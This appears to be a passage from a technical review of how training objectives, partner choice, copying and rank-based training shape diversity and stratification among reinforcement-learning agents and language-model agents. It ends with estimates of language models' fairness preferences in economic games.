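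Comparing the mixed populations with one another is a fairer test of spread, because they include several standard deviations for each average. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread went with a slightly higher median when the average was high (p = 0.03). The corresponding effect in Cleanup was not significant (p = 0.30). This is modest evidence that mixing helps, and only in HarvestPatch.

A high median also doesn't mean that the agents learned a general policy. An agent with a general policy should do well with unfamiliar partners, but the agents in this experiment only played with members of their own population.

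Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, did test agents with unfamiliar partners. They first trained agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in spatial versions of three two-player games. As in the version used by Mohamed and colleagues, the angle sets fixed weights instead of a target:

$$\hat r_i = r_i\cos\theta_i + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta_i$$

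An agent at −15° therefore loses reward whenever the others earn more.

Agents with different angles learned distinct policies, and those with higher angles cooperated more. Four purely selfish agents trained the same way stayed similar to one another. The same contrast appeared in a game where five agents eat mushrooms that benefit either the eater or the others.

The differences in behaviour follow almost directly from the rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma the researchers used, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each agent 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Under the formula above, whatever its partner does, an agent does better by cooperating if its angle is over 34° and by defecting if its angle is under 14°. By choosing two angles on each side of this range, the researchers had in effect already divided the agents into cooperators and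 defectors.

They then trained one new selfish agent against these partners and another against the selfish ones. They tested both with partners that neither had trained with, including some that retaliate against defection. A score of 1 is the best result of any agent tested, and 0 is the worst.

| Game | Trained with mixed partners | Trained with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.88 | 0.86 |
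| Chicken | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Mushrooms | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Training with mixed partners gave slightly better results in the stag hunt and the mushroom game, and worse results in the other two. In the stag hunt, the new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, while the agent trained with selfish partners always defected. In the prisoner's dilemma, none of the mixed partners retaliated, so the new agent learned to defect against everyone and did worse against partners that retaliated. In a variant where the training partners also included earlier versions of themselves, training with selfish partners gave better results in all four games.

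These scores average only three training runs, but they do not support a general advantage for mixed populations. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) likewise found that training with diverse partners improved performance in some games but not others. They also found that behaviour becomes more diverse as populations grow, so agents do not need different preferences to give each other varied experience.

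The mixed populations do show how agents' behaviour varied with their objectives. McKee and colleagues studied one mixed population per game, each with an average target of 75°, over 100 episodes. In Cleanup, each extra degree in an agent's target was associated with 1.68 more units of pollution cleaned per episode, a difference of about 25 units between agents whose targets were 15° apart. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch and kept farther away from other agents. In both games, agents with higher targets earned less relative to their group. These are average trends, so they do not show whether the agents formed separate classes.

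### Choosing partners

Agents in these experiments could not choose whom they played with. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) describes a simulation in which agents can. Each agent sees what the others did in their previous interactions, picks a partner, and plays a social dilemma with it. The agents are selfish, but they learn to cooperate.

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) replaces such simulations with a mathematical model. Its agents are also selfish, and each cooperates with a probability that changes only through learning. Defecting earns an agent *c* more than cooperating, whatever its partner does, and a cooperating partner adds *b* to its payoff. Two agents stay together if both cooperated, and otherwise each gets a new partner at random.

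An agent that has just cooperated may keep its partner only if the partner also cooperated. The partners it keeps are therefore more cooperative than average. In the next round, its partner's expected chance of cooperating exceeds the population average by the variance of that chance across the population. If half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and half 10%, the average is 50% and the variance is 0.16, so the expected chance is 66%. If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is zero and cooperating does not lead to better partners.

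Over two rounds, a tendency to cooperate costs 2*c*, and cooperation grows if

$$b \times \text{variance} > 2c$$

With the population above and *c* = 1, *b* has to be more than 12.5. The variance of a probability can't exceed 1/4, so *b* must always be at least eight times *c* in the two-round case. (Russell and colleagues give four times, which doesn't match their own formula.) The requirement is weaker when agents play more rounds.

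A rule that keeps two agents together only if both defected works equally well over two rounds, because defectors stay paired with other defectors. If pairs always stay together or always separate, the population converges on defection.

The model also predicts that selfish agents with the same objective will remain different. Over two rounds, all agents drift towards cooperation, which eventually reduces the variance among them until the benefit of better partners no longer exceeds the payoff lost by cooperating. Learning stops there, before everyone cooperates fully. The remaining differences date from the start, since learning moves every agent in the same direction and never reverses their order. A population that starts out uniform cannot move away from defection this way unless random variation in learning first makes its members different.

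When agents have different objectives, they may not prefer cooperative partners. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained populations of sixteen agents that choose partners for a prisoner's dilemma. One of the nine types of agent is selfish, and the others learn from a moral reward, or its opposite, instead of the game's payoff. One type is rewarded for equal payoffs and another for unequal ones. Each population contains eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

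Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, when most agents maximised the pair's total payoff or received a reward for cooperating with anyone. Populations with a majority of equality-seeking agents cooperated less, because mutual defection is just as equal as mutual cooperation. Unlike Fehr–Schmidt agents, these agents get no direct reward from their own payoff, so they have no reason to prefer the better of the two equal outcomes. But they led the one selfish agent among them to cooperate nearly 40% of the time, while selfish agents in the other populations mostly defected.

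The strangest result came from agents that follow a norm against defecting on a partner that cooperated in its last game. Breaking the norm lowers their reward by 5, and nothing else affects their reward. They cooperate almost all the time, but every agent occasionally acts at random, so they break the norm about 2.5% of the time when their partner has just cooperated. They cannot break it with a partner that has just defected. They therefore learned to choose defectors, who repeatedly exploited them.

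In the simulations by Tennant and colleagues, the population became stratified by payoffs. The norm-followers earned less than any other type, while two hostile types earned especially large amounts. The researchers had chosen the types, so the division by objectives was part of the design. The exploitation of the norm-followers arose in training, as they learned to seek out the hostile agents.

### Teams among agents with the same objective

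Preferences that agents have during training can also produce groups that last after those preferences are removed. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) divided agents into random teams at the start of each training episode. Teammates received random shares of each other's rewards, but each agent had only unreliable information about who was on its team. After training, Baker tested the agents with purely selfish rewards.

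In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other but defected against a partner that always defected. Baker's explanation is that an agent unsure whether its partner is a friend must judge by the partner's actions. Cooperation depended on unequal knowledge, and the agents went back to defecting when both received the same unreliable information.

Another game rewards agents for pairing up. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. With five players, at least one is always left out. Groups of five ordinary selfish learners formed no pairs, while the agents trained with random preferences formed pairs that often lasted for most of an episode.

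In a third game, three agents have to eat to survive, but there is only enough food for two. Among ordinary selfish learners, deaths were spread fairly evenly. Agents trained with random preferences died less often overall, but the same agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, because the other two had teamed up to keep it away from the food.

The three agents had the same selfish objective and appear to have used the same neural network, which would make their policies identical. But each had its own memory, so what happened early in an episode could determine which agents formed the team and which was left out. This is stratification within an episode, and nothing in the results suggests that the same agent was left out from one episode to the next.

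The agents had practised being in teams, although Baker didn't decide who would team up with whom. With three agents, one training episode in three used the same two-against-one split that later appeared in the food game. In the pairing game, teams were less stable when Baker instead gave every agent a random share in every other agent's reward. Baker also made food scarce, which probably set the team's size at two.

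### Evolving the preferences

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used selection to set the agents' preferences, which the researchers chose themselves in all the experiments above. They trained populations of fifty agents on Cleanup and Harvest in groups of five. A small neural network turned the recent rewards of all five players into an intrinsic reward for each agent. The agents learned their policies by ordinary training, while the reward networks evolved more slowly through copying and mutation.

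The result depended on how Wang and colleagues organised selection:

| Reward networks | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Total return near 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected by that agent's return | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected by that agent's return | Cooperative agents play together | High returns in both |
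| One shared by each group, selected by the group's return | Random | High returns in both |

The second row fits the theory of selection, since an agent that gives up payoff to help random partners falls behind those it helps. Both remedies change who benefits from cooperation. In the third row, the researchers rank agents by how cooperative they have recently been and group those of similar rank, so the population is already divided by behaviour. But grouping did not help when the agents had no reward networks.

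The fourth row comes closest to a case where selection produces uniform objectives. But all five players in an episode share a reward network by design, and the network's success depends on their total return. Selection could therefore determine which preference the players shared, but not whether they shared one. Returns were about as high as with the inequity-averse reward that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand.

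The evolved preferences differed between the games. Wang and colleagues interpret the Cleanup networks as showing that it was enough for agents to gain reward when others did, which is closer to altruism than to inequity aversion. This interpretation fits McKee and colleagues' results, where only populations with high average targets kept the river clean. The Harvest networks were more complex, with two large weights of opposite sign. Payoffs in Harvest were very equal when the networks used past rewards, and less equal when they used forecasts of future rewards. In Cleanup, equality was generally lower and less stable, even when the group did well.

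Which preferences survive can also depend on whether agents can recognise them. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulates this with eight language-model agents, two for each of four moral types. When food was plentiful and everyone could see the others' types, agents that favoured their own family survived most often, in six runs out of eight. When types were hidden, agents that helped everyone survived in all four runs, and those that favoured their family survived in only two. These are very few runs, but a plausible explanation is that an agent that helps everyone does not need to know its partner's type, so it cannot mistake a cooperative partner for a selfish one.

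## Training by rank or relative score

Researchers often score agents against one another without wanting them to care about their relative position. The comparison may only reduce noise in training or help decide which agents to copy. It also teaches an agent to outdo the others only if the agent's actions can change the scores it is compared with.

### Baselines and objectives

Most of the agents below learn by policy gradient. An agent tries actions, and training makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. If π(*a*) is the probability of action *a* and *r*(*a*) is its reward, the average update is

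$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a) = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a)$$

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. The right-hand side is the direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

Now subtract a number *b* from every reward. If *b* is the same whatever the agent does, the average update changes by

$$-b\sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a) = -b\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = 0$$

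because the probabilities always add up to 1. Researchers call such a number a baseline. A well-chosen baseline makes individual updates less noisy, but the agent still learns to maximise its own reward. It makes no difference where *b* comes from. It could even be another agent's reward, as long as the first agent's action doesn't affect it.

If the agent's action affects the co-player's reward, *b* depends on *a* and no longer drops out of the expected gradient. Subtracting the co-player's reward then subtracts the gradient of that reward's expected value, so the agent learns to maximise its own expected reward minus the co-player's.

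Suppose an agent can either pick apples, which gives it and its co-player 3 each, or raid the co-player, which gives the agent 2 and the co-player none. If it raids with probability *p*, its expected reward is 3 − *p*, so training lowers *p*. Subtracting a constant 3 leaves −*p*, and training still lowers *p*. But subtracting the co-player's reward gives 0 for picking and 2 for raiding, an average of 2*p*. Training now raises *p*, even though the agent gets one fewer apple by raiding than by picking.

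| What training subtracts from the agent's reward | Can the agent's action change it? | What the agent learns to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Its own average over past episodes | No | Its own reward |
| The average of agents in separate copies of the game | No | Its own reward |
| The average of its co-players in the same episode | Yes | Its lead over them |

Rank objectives don't fit this scheme, because a rank is not a reward minus a baseline. They can change what an agent learns even when the agent can't affect the others' scores. Suppose the other agents always score 6, and an agent can either score 6 or take a gamble with a 60% chance of 7 and a 40% chance of 0. The gamble lowers its average score from 6 to 4.2, but it wins first place 60% of the time instead of always tying.

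### Group relative policy optimization

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for training language models to reason. The model answers the same question several times, and an automatic checker usually marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets the score

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is its mark, μ is the group's average mark and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58.

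This looks like a relative-payoff objective. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the group's average is the same as subtracting the average of the *other* answers, apart from a constant factor:

$$R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

Here *G* is the number of answers and $b_i$ is the average mark of the others. The expression in brackets has the same form as the difference objective.

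The answers in a group are independent of one another, as *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes in its derivation of the method. One answer cannot lower another's mark, so the others' average is only a baseline. The relative scores in a group add up to zero, as difference scores do, but the model can keep improving because these scores only determine which of its answers become more likely.

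Dividing by the standard deviation does change the objective. For large groups, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show that the model no longer maximises its probability *p* of answering correctly, but 2 arcsin √*p*. A small improvement in *p* then counts with a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which is 2 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 4.6 for one it gets right 5% or 95% of the time.

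This is still not a reason to outdo anyone. On any single question the new objective rises whenever *p* does, and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes it as a monotone rescaling of the probability of a correct answer. The division only shifts effort between questions, towards very hard and very easy ones. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 questions and eight answers to each, the success rate on the hardest quarter reached 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. (Their simulated model had a separate parameter for each question, so it could not transfer what it learned from one question to another.)

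The shift can matter more when the reward combines several goals. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan vehicle trajectories, notes that a reward's size may reflect its priority, and that dividing by the standard deviation can distort these priorities.

### Why a model's answers become alike

Models trained with GRPO often come to give less varied answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) isolates this effect in a small test with three correct answers. Even when the model starts equally likely to give each of them, it favours a single one after GRPO training, while its overall accuracy stays high.

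All correct answers in a group get the same score, so the one that appears most often gets the most reinforcement. If three correct answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, ten samples will contain about five, three and two of them, and the first will get about 2.5 times as much reinforcement as the third. If the answers start out equally likely, one gains a small lead by chance, and the lead then grows. An answer that becomes too rare to appear in the samples cannot recover.

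Comparing answers doesn't seem to cause the drift. Subtracting the average leaves the expected update unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation scales all the scores in a group equally. A model trained on plain right-or-wrong marks should therefore drift in the same way. The objective rewards all correct answers equally, and learning by sampling amplifies small differences.

The loss of variety does measurable harm. According to *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), earlier studies found that this kind of training can make a model more accurate on a single try but less likely than the original model to find a correct answer in many tries. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) predicts that this will happen mainly on tests with many questions that the model can solve with enough tries but not yet reliably.

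It can also stop training. *STARE* (2026) describes how the answers within a group become alike as training goes on, which limits the number of useful training steps. If all the answers in a group get the same mark, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen with 44% of 215,608 mathematics problems at a group size of eight, based on how often one language model solved each problem. Many of these problems were too easy or too hard, so the figure does not measure lost variety.

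*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) sorts the existing remedies into rewards for varied output, rewards for solving a question at least once in several tries, and changes to the training data or settings. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) tested three ways to keep output varied under GRPO, and all helped to some degree. One adds a bonus only when variety falls below a target, but the target needs careful tuning. *STARE* reports that sampling more randomly only delays the loss of variety.

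The narrowing described so far is in one model's answers, not across a population. If a researcher runs several agents on the same trained model, they all have its narrowed range of behaviour. Their uniformity then comes from their shared parameters, whatever objective the model was trained on.

### When several agents train together

With several agents, the result depends on which returns the trainer groups together. Suppose an agent earns 10 in an episode while its two co-players earn 6 and 2. The trainer then replays the episode three more times from the same start, and the agent earns 4, 6 and 8. Subtracting the average of those three returns from 10 gives a score of 4, with the replays serving only as a baseline. If the trainer instead subtracts the co-players' average return in the original episode, the score is 6, and the agent learns to widen its lead over them.

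The best-known multi-agent version of GRPO is MAGRPO. A team of language models attempts the same task several times, and the trainer compares the team's total return across attempts (*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, 2026). Every member gets the same score, so none gains by outdoing a teammate. *MAS-OPD* (2026) uses MAGRPO as a baseline, alongside ordinary GRPO applied to the team's output.

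Ordinary GRPO may not transfer well to teams. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, reports that GRPO was unstable when used unchanged with several agents, and that training converged again when each agent's scores were normalised separately.

Some teams are uniform by design because their agents share one policy. *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems via Heterogeneous-Group-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, if all agents share their parameters and reward, one multi-agent version of GRPO makes exactly the same updates as GRPO on a single model. The agents can still do different jobs because they receive different instructions.

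Comparing co-players within an episode can destroy cooperation in games where their interests conflict, as the difference objective does in the stag hunt described earlier. In experiments by Madhushani and colleagues, agents that lost reward when others earned more likewise cooperated less than agents that gained reward in that case.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) discusses rewards that penalise an agent only for earning less than average. These one-sided penalties can instead support cooperation if agents can punish each other, as with the fines in Harvest. Unlike a reward for the margin, they give the leader no reason to extend its lead.

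### Population-based training

Training can also use relative scores to decide which agents survive. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the standard method. It was a way to choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that researchers otherwise have to tune by hand. In one common version it works as follows:

1. Many agents train in parallel, each with its own network and hyperparameters.
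2. After a fixed amount of training, the method ranks them by recent reward.
3. Each agent in the bottom 20% discards its network and copies the network and hyperparameters of a random agent in the top 20%.
4. The method multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, and all the agents resume training.

Each agent still learns from its own reward. The ranking affects only which networks the method copies.

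The copying steadily reduces the number of original agents with surviving descendants. Take ten agents, A to J, ranked from best to worst. Each round, copies of the top two overwrite the bottom two. Suppose for simplicity that each copy ranks just behind its original and the order otherwise stays the same.

| Round | Agents descended from each original | Surviving lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Start | One each from A to J | 10 |
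| 1 | A 2, B 2, C to H 1 each | 8 |
| 2 | A 4, B 2, C to F 1 each | 6 |
| 3 | A 6, B 2, C and D 1 each | 4 |
| 4 | A 8, B 2 | 2 |
| 5 | A 10 | 1 |

Even if the rankings were pure luck, a single lineage would take over the population, after 40 rounds on average. A lineage that disappears cannot return, so the number of lineages can only fall. Jaderberg and colleagues traced the ancestry of two of their populations and found that in both, all the final agents descended from one initial agent, although several large families had coexisted for a long time.

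Agents with a common ancestor can still become different, because each one keeps learning after it is copied, with slightly different hyperparameters and different experiences. But they have to diverge again from the same starting point.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) found in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* that copying made the agents' scores almost equal. They trained eight instances of a small language model on logic puzzles, once with well-tuned settings and once with poor ones. The table gives average accuracy on test puzzles late in training, with the best and worst models chosen by their results on a separate set of puzzles.

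| Starting settings | Method | All eight | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Independent training | 75.4% | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Tuned | Copying only | 77.7% | 77.8% | 77.5% |
| Tuned | Copying and changing settings | 77.6% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Poor | Independent training | 40.9% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Poor | Copying only | 70.1% | 70.5% | 69.7% |
| Poor | Copying and changing settings | 76.4% | 76.7% | 75.8% |

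With poor settings, the gap between the best and worst models was 19 points under independent training and about 1 point with copying. All the models were rewarded for correct answers, so the convergence came from copying, not from the objective. The worst model with copying also did far better than the best without it. The models still differed in some respects, since with tuned settings the population used two different training algorithms throughout.

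Similar scores don't prove similar behaviour, but there is some evidence about behaviour too. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), the population-based method had the least varied behaviour of three population methods on six of eleven tasks.

Copying can also remove variety that would have been useful later. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) trained 32 agents to control simulated bodies, such as a walking humanoid. They ranked the agents every million steps and replaced the bottom quarter with copies from the top quarter. After 50 million steps, this method roughly matched or beat 32 independent runs with random hyperparameters on most tasks. After a billion steps, its best agent was behind on four of the five tasks. On a two-legged walking task, it scored 3,870, compared with 7,005 for the independent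 runs.

Part of the problem was that low learning rates give quick gains and so spread too early. To separate this from the effect of copying networks, Doulazmi and colleagues fixed all hyperparameters and let agents copy only each other's networks. On some tasks the population still did worse than independent runs. They attribute this to lost diversity. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the scores and did not compare the agents' behaviour.

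Their remedy divides the population into four groups of eight agents, which copy within their group every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps, depending on the group. A weak agent can also import a better network from another group. Groups that copy less often take only networks, not hyperparameters, from groups that copy more often, so short-sighted hyperparameters don't spread to them. This version scored 9,545 on the walking task and performed best on all five tasks. The groups are lasting subgroups by design, but they differ in how often they copy, not in their members' objectives.

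In all these experiments, the agents trained on separate tasks or in separate copies of an environment, so an agent could outscore the others only by raising its own score. If agents share an environment, one can also survive by lowering the others' scores, as the theory of relative selection predicts.

### Leagues and games without a best strategy

Making agents alike can be a disadvantage in games where no single strategy beats all others. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a game transitive if, whenever one strategy beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third, so rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive.

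In self-play, an agent trains against the latest version of itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this assumes transitivity, since beating the latest version is progress only if it also means beating the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts by playing rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, even though each version beats the last. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) observed such cycles in a repeated version of the game, but not when the agent trained against all of its past versions.

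A relative objective does not change this cycle. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the difference objective is twice the player's own payoff. The cycle comes from the game and the choice of opponents.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that many real games combine differences in playing strength with cycles among strategies of similar strength. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height is playing strength and the width at each height is the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. Where there are many cycles, an agent needs a varied population of opponents to keep improving.

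AlphaStar, a system for the strategy game StarCraft II, was the best-known attempt to provide such a population. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained it in a league of strategies and counter-strategies, and it ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the league had three types of agent:

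| Type | Trains against | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and all earlier agents | Beat everyone |
| Main exploiter | The main agents | Find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | All earlier agents | Find weaknesses shared across the league |

Each of the game's three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, so twelve agents were learning at a time. The exploiters exist to expose the main agent's flaws "rather than maximizing their own win rate", according to a DeepMind statement quoted in PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster*. The designers therefore deliberately kept the population stratified by objective.

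Assigning agents different roles does not guarantee varied behaviour. *TStarBot-X* (2020) built a smaller league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Its agents kept improving, but the variety of their strategies remained limited. The choice of opponents can matter even when all agents have the same role. *Pick Your Battles* (2021) trained one population in which every agent played all the others and another in which each played only itself. As training went on, some agents' strategies changed together in the first population, while those in the second changed independently.

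Language-model training has begun to use similar divisions. *PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) trained a population of teachers that write problems and students that solve them. Each agent adds its own small set of trainable weights to a shared, frozen language model. A single model that both wrote and solved problems settled on easy ones it could reliably solve. In the population, the teachers' problems became more complex, the students' success rates rose and fell, and the range of problems kept growing. Separate roles and a small set of separate weights were enough to keep the agents different from one another.

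### Dominance hierarchies without a taste for dominance

Lasting classes can form even when training doesn't compare agents. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents to play Chicken in random pairs. If both agents yield, each gets 0, and if both stand firm, each gets −10. If only one stands firm, it gets 5 and the other gets −2. Each agent had its own network, learned only from its own payoff, and saw only which opponent it faced.

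In the groups, the agents in each pair settled into fixed roles, with one standing firm and the other yielding. These relationships usually formed a ranking in which the top agent dominated all five others, the next dominated four, and so on. The order was arbitrary, and the 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C, and C dominating A.

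An agent's payoff depends on its place on the ladder. The agent that dominates all the others earns 5 per game, and the ones below it earn 3.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2. The population is therefore stratified by both behaviour and payoffs, although all the agents have the same objective. All but the lowest agent still earn more than they would if the agents could not tell each other apart and played the mixed equilibrium, where each would earn about −0.77 per game.

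Rachum and colleagues tested whether the hierarchy depends on recognition by sometimes replacing the opponent's identity with a random one. The more often they did this, the weaker the dominance relationships became. The agents' separate networks may also matter, but the researchers did not test agents that shared a network.

A hierarchy can also persist after most of its members are replaced. Rachum and colleagues moved some experienced agents into a group of untrained ones. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the relationships among the newcomers matched those among the agents they had replaced about 80% of the time in the median case, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The experienced agents treated each newcomer according to the position it had taken over. A newcomer that kept losing to them probably learned to yield to other newcomers too.

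Adding a relative-payoff objective could preserve such a hierarchy or remove it. Suppose each agent compares its payoff with its current opponent's, so the gap is 7 whenever one stands firm and the other yields. In equilibrium, inequity-averse agents keep their opposite roles as long as α is below 8/7 and β is below 5/7. The average human values reported by Nunnari and Pozzi are well within this range. If only β exceeds its limit, all the agents yield and earn 0, compared with an average of 1.5 on the ladder. If only α exceeds its limit, they all stand firm and earn −10.

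The difference objective also leads everyone to stand firm if agents compare themselves only with their current opponent. Yielding to a firm opponent leaves an agent 7 behind, while standing firm leaves the two level. But if each agent compares itself with the average of all five others, standing firm against a firm opponent lowers its own payoff by 8 and that average by only 3. So it yields, and the hierarchy remains an equilibrium.

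## Language-model agents: measured preferences and group behaviour

Any concern an ordinary language model shows for relative payoffs comes from its training text and later training to be helpful, since nobody sets α and β directly. Researchers therefore estimate the two weights as they do for people, by fitting a utility function to choices in economic games.

### High guilt and low envy

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game. They ran 50 sessions of 18 scenarios, each in a fresh conversation, and adapted the instructions and payoffs from an experiment with 112 people.

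In the prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time when the other player cooperated, while people did so 31% of the time. In one version, a second mover who defected would get 90 instead of 45 and leave the other player with 10. Defecting earns 45 more but puts the player 80 ahead, so a Fehr–Schmidt agent cooperates only if β is above 0.56. GPT-4o cooperated in 90% of these sessions.

GPT-4o also accepted 96% of the time when the proposer took 80 and left it 20, although rejecting would have given both players 10. An agent with α above 0.17 would have rejected the offer.

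*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* describes the same experiment but gives different estimates, shown in the second row below. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Google's Gemma-7B play an ultimatum game 100 times for each sum from 2 to 10.

| Player | α (envy) | β (guilt) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, other estimate | 0.18 | 0.67 |
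| Gemma-7B | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| People, in the games GPT-4o played | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The envy figures are unreliable. The two estimates for GPT-4o differ by far more than their standard errors can explain. Gemma-7B accepted almost any positive offer, and a responder who accepts 1 out of 10 can't have an α above 0.125, so its estimate of 0.45 looks much too high. The guilt figures are more consistent, and *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in several models. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did in a dictator game, where the other player has no say, and every model tested except DeepSeek accepted lower offers than people did in an ultimatum game.

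Agents with high guilt and low envy are easy to exploit. In the earlier public goods game with ten players and a return of 0.75, contributors with GPT-4o's first pair of estimates would tolerate up to five free riders, compared with up to two when α = β = 0.6. With five free riders, the five contributors would earn 37.5 each and the free riders 47.5 each, so the group could stay split between contributors and better-paid free riders.

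But that calculation assumes GPT-4o responds to payoffs, and it hardly did. It cooperated 90% to 100% of the time in each of the six versions of the prisoner's dilemma, while people's rate varied from 15% to 50%. A fixed habit of cooperating with cooperators would explain its choices about as well as guilt does. Not all models have this habit. Lu and colleagues found that two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports free riding by reasoning models in public goods games.

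### Why an equal split says little about β

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of estimates. It tested open-weight models in a dictator game. Most offered about half, but Google's Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing.

As with people, an offer of half shows only that β is at least 0.5. To get an exact figure, Cook and colleagues assumed that a model chooses an offer *p*, as a share of the total, with probability proportional to

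$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1-p-\beta\max(1-2p,0)-\alpha\max(2p-1,0)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where λ measures randomness. (Their paper swaps the names α and β.) They conclude that most models are more averse to inequality than people are. Converted from logarithms, their estimates of β run from 0.17 to 3.7, and eight of the nine are above 1, the limit that Fehr and Schmidt considered plausible.

These figures are unreliable because the formula has three unknowns, but the probabilities depend on only two quantities, (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ. For the smallest Mistral model, the published estimates are about β = 1.8, α = 1.7 and λ = 0.34, but β = 0.9, α = 0.16 and λ = 0.10 predict almost the same offers. The equal splits suggest that β is above the human average of 0.33, but they don't show by how much.

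### Small changes in wording

Cook and colleagues also varied the prompt. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% when it advised "Player A", 16% when the prompt addressed it as a participant, and 44% when the prompt described the game in the third person and then gave it Player A's role. Presenting the same payoffs as a currency trade moved models towards keeping everything, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing under this framing.

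Telling a model to play a particular person had less effect. Cook and colleagues used 60 detailed personas and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. The choice of persona explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% in any other model's.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found equally large shifts in an ultimatum game. Average offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for a small Llama model. Llama 3.3 70B gave away essentially all of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended offering about 10% when a person asked for advice on playing against an AI. One pair of parameters can't describe both answers. If the model expected the other player to accept half, offering more than half would require an α below −0.5, meaning that it liked being behind.

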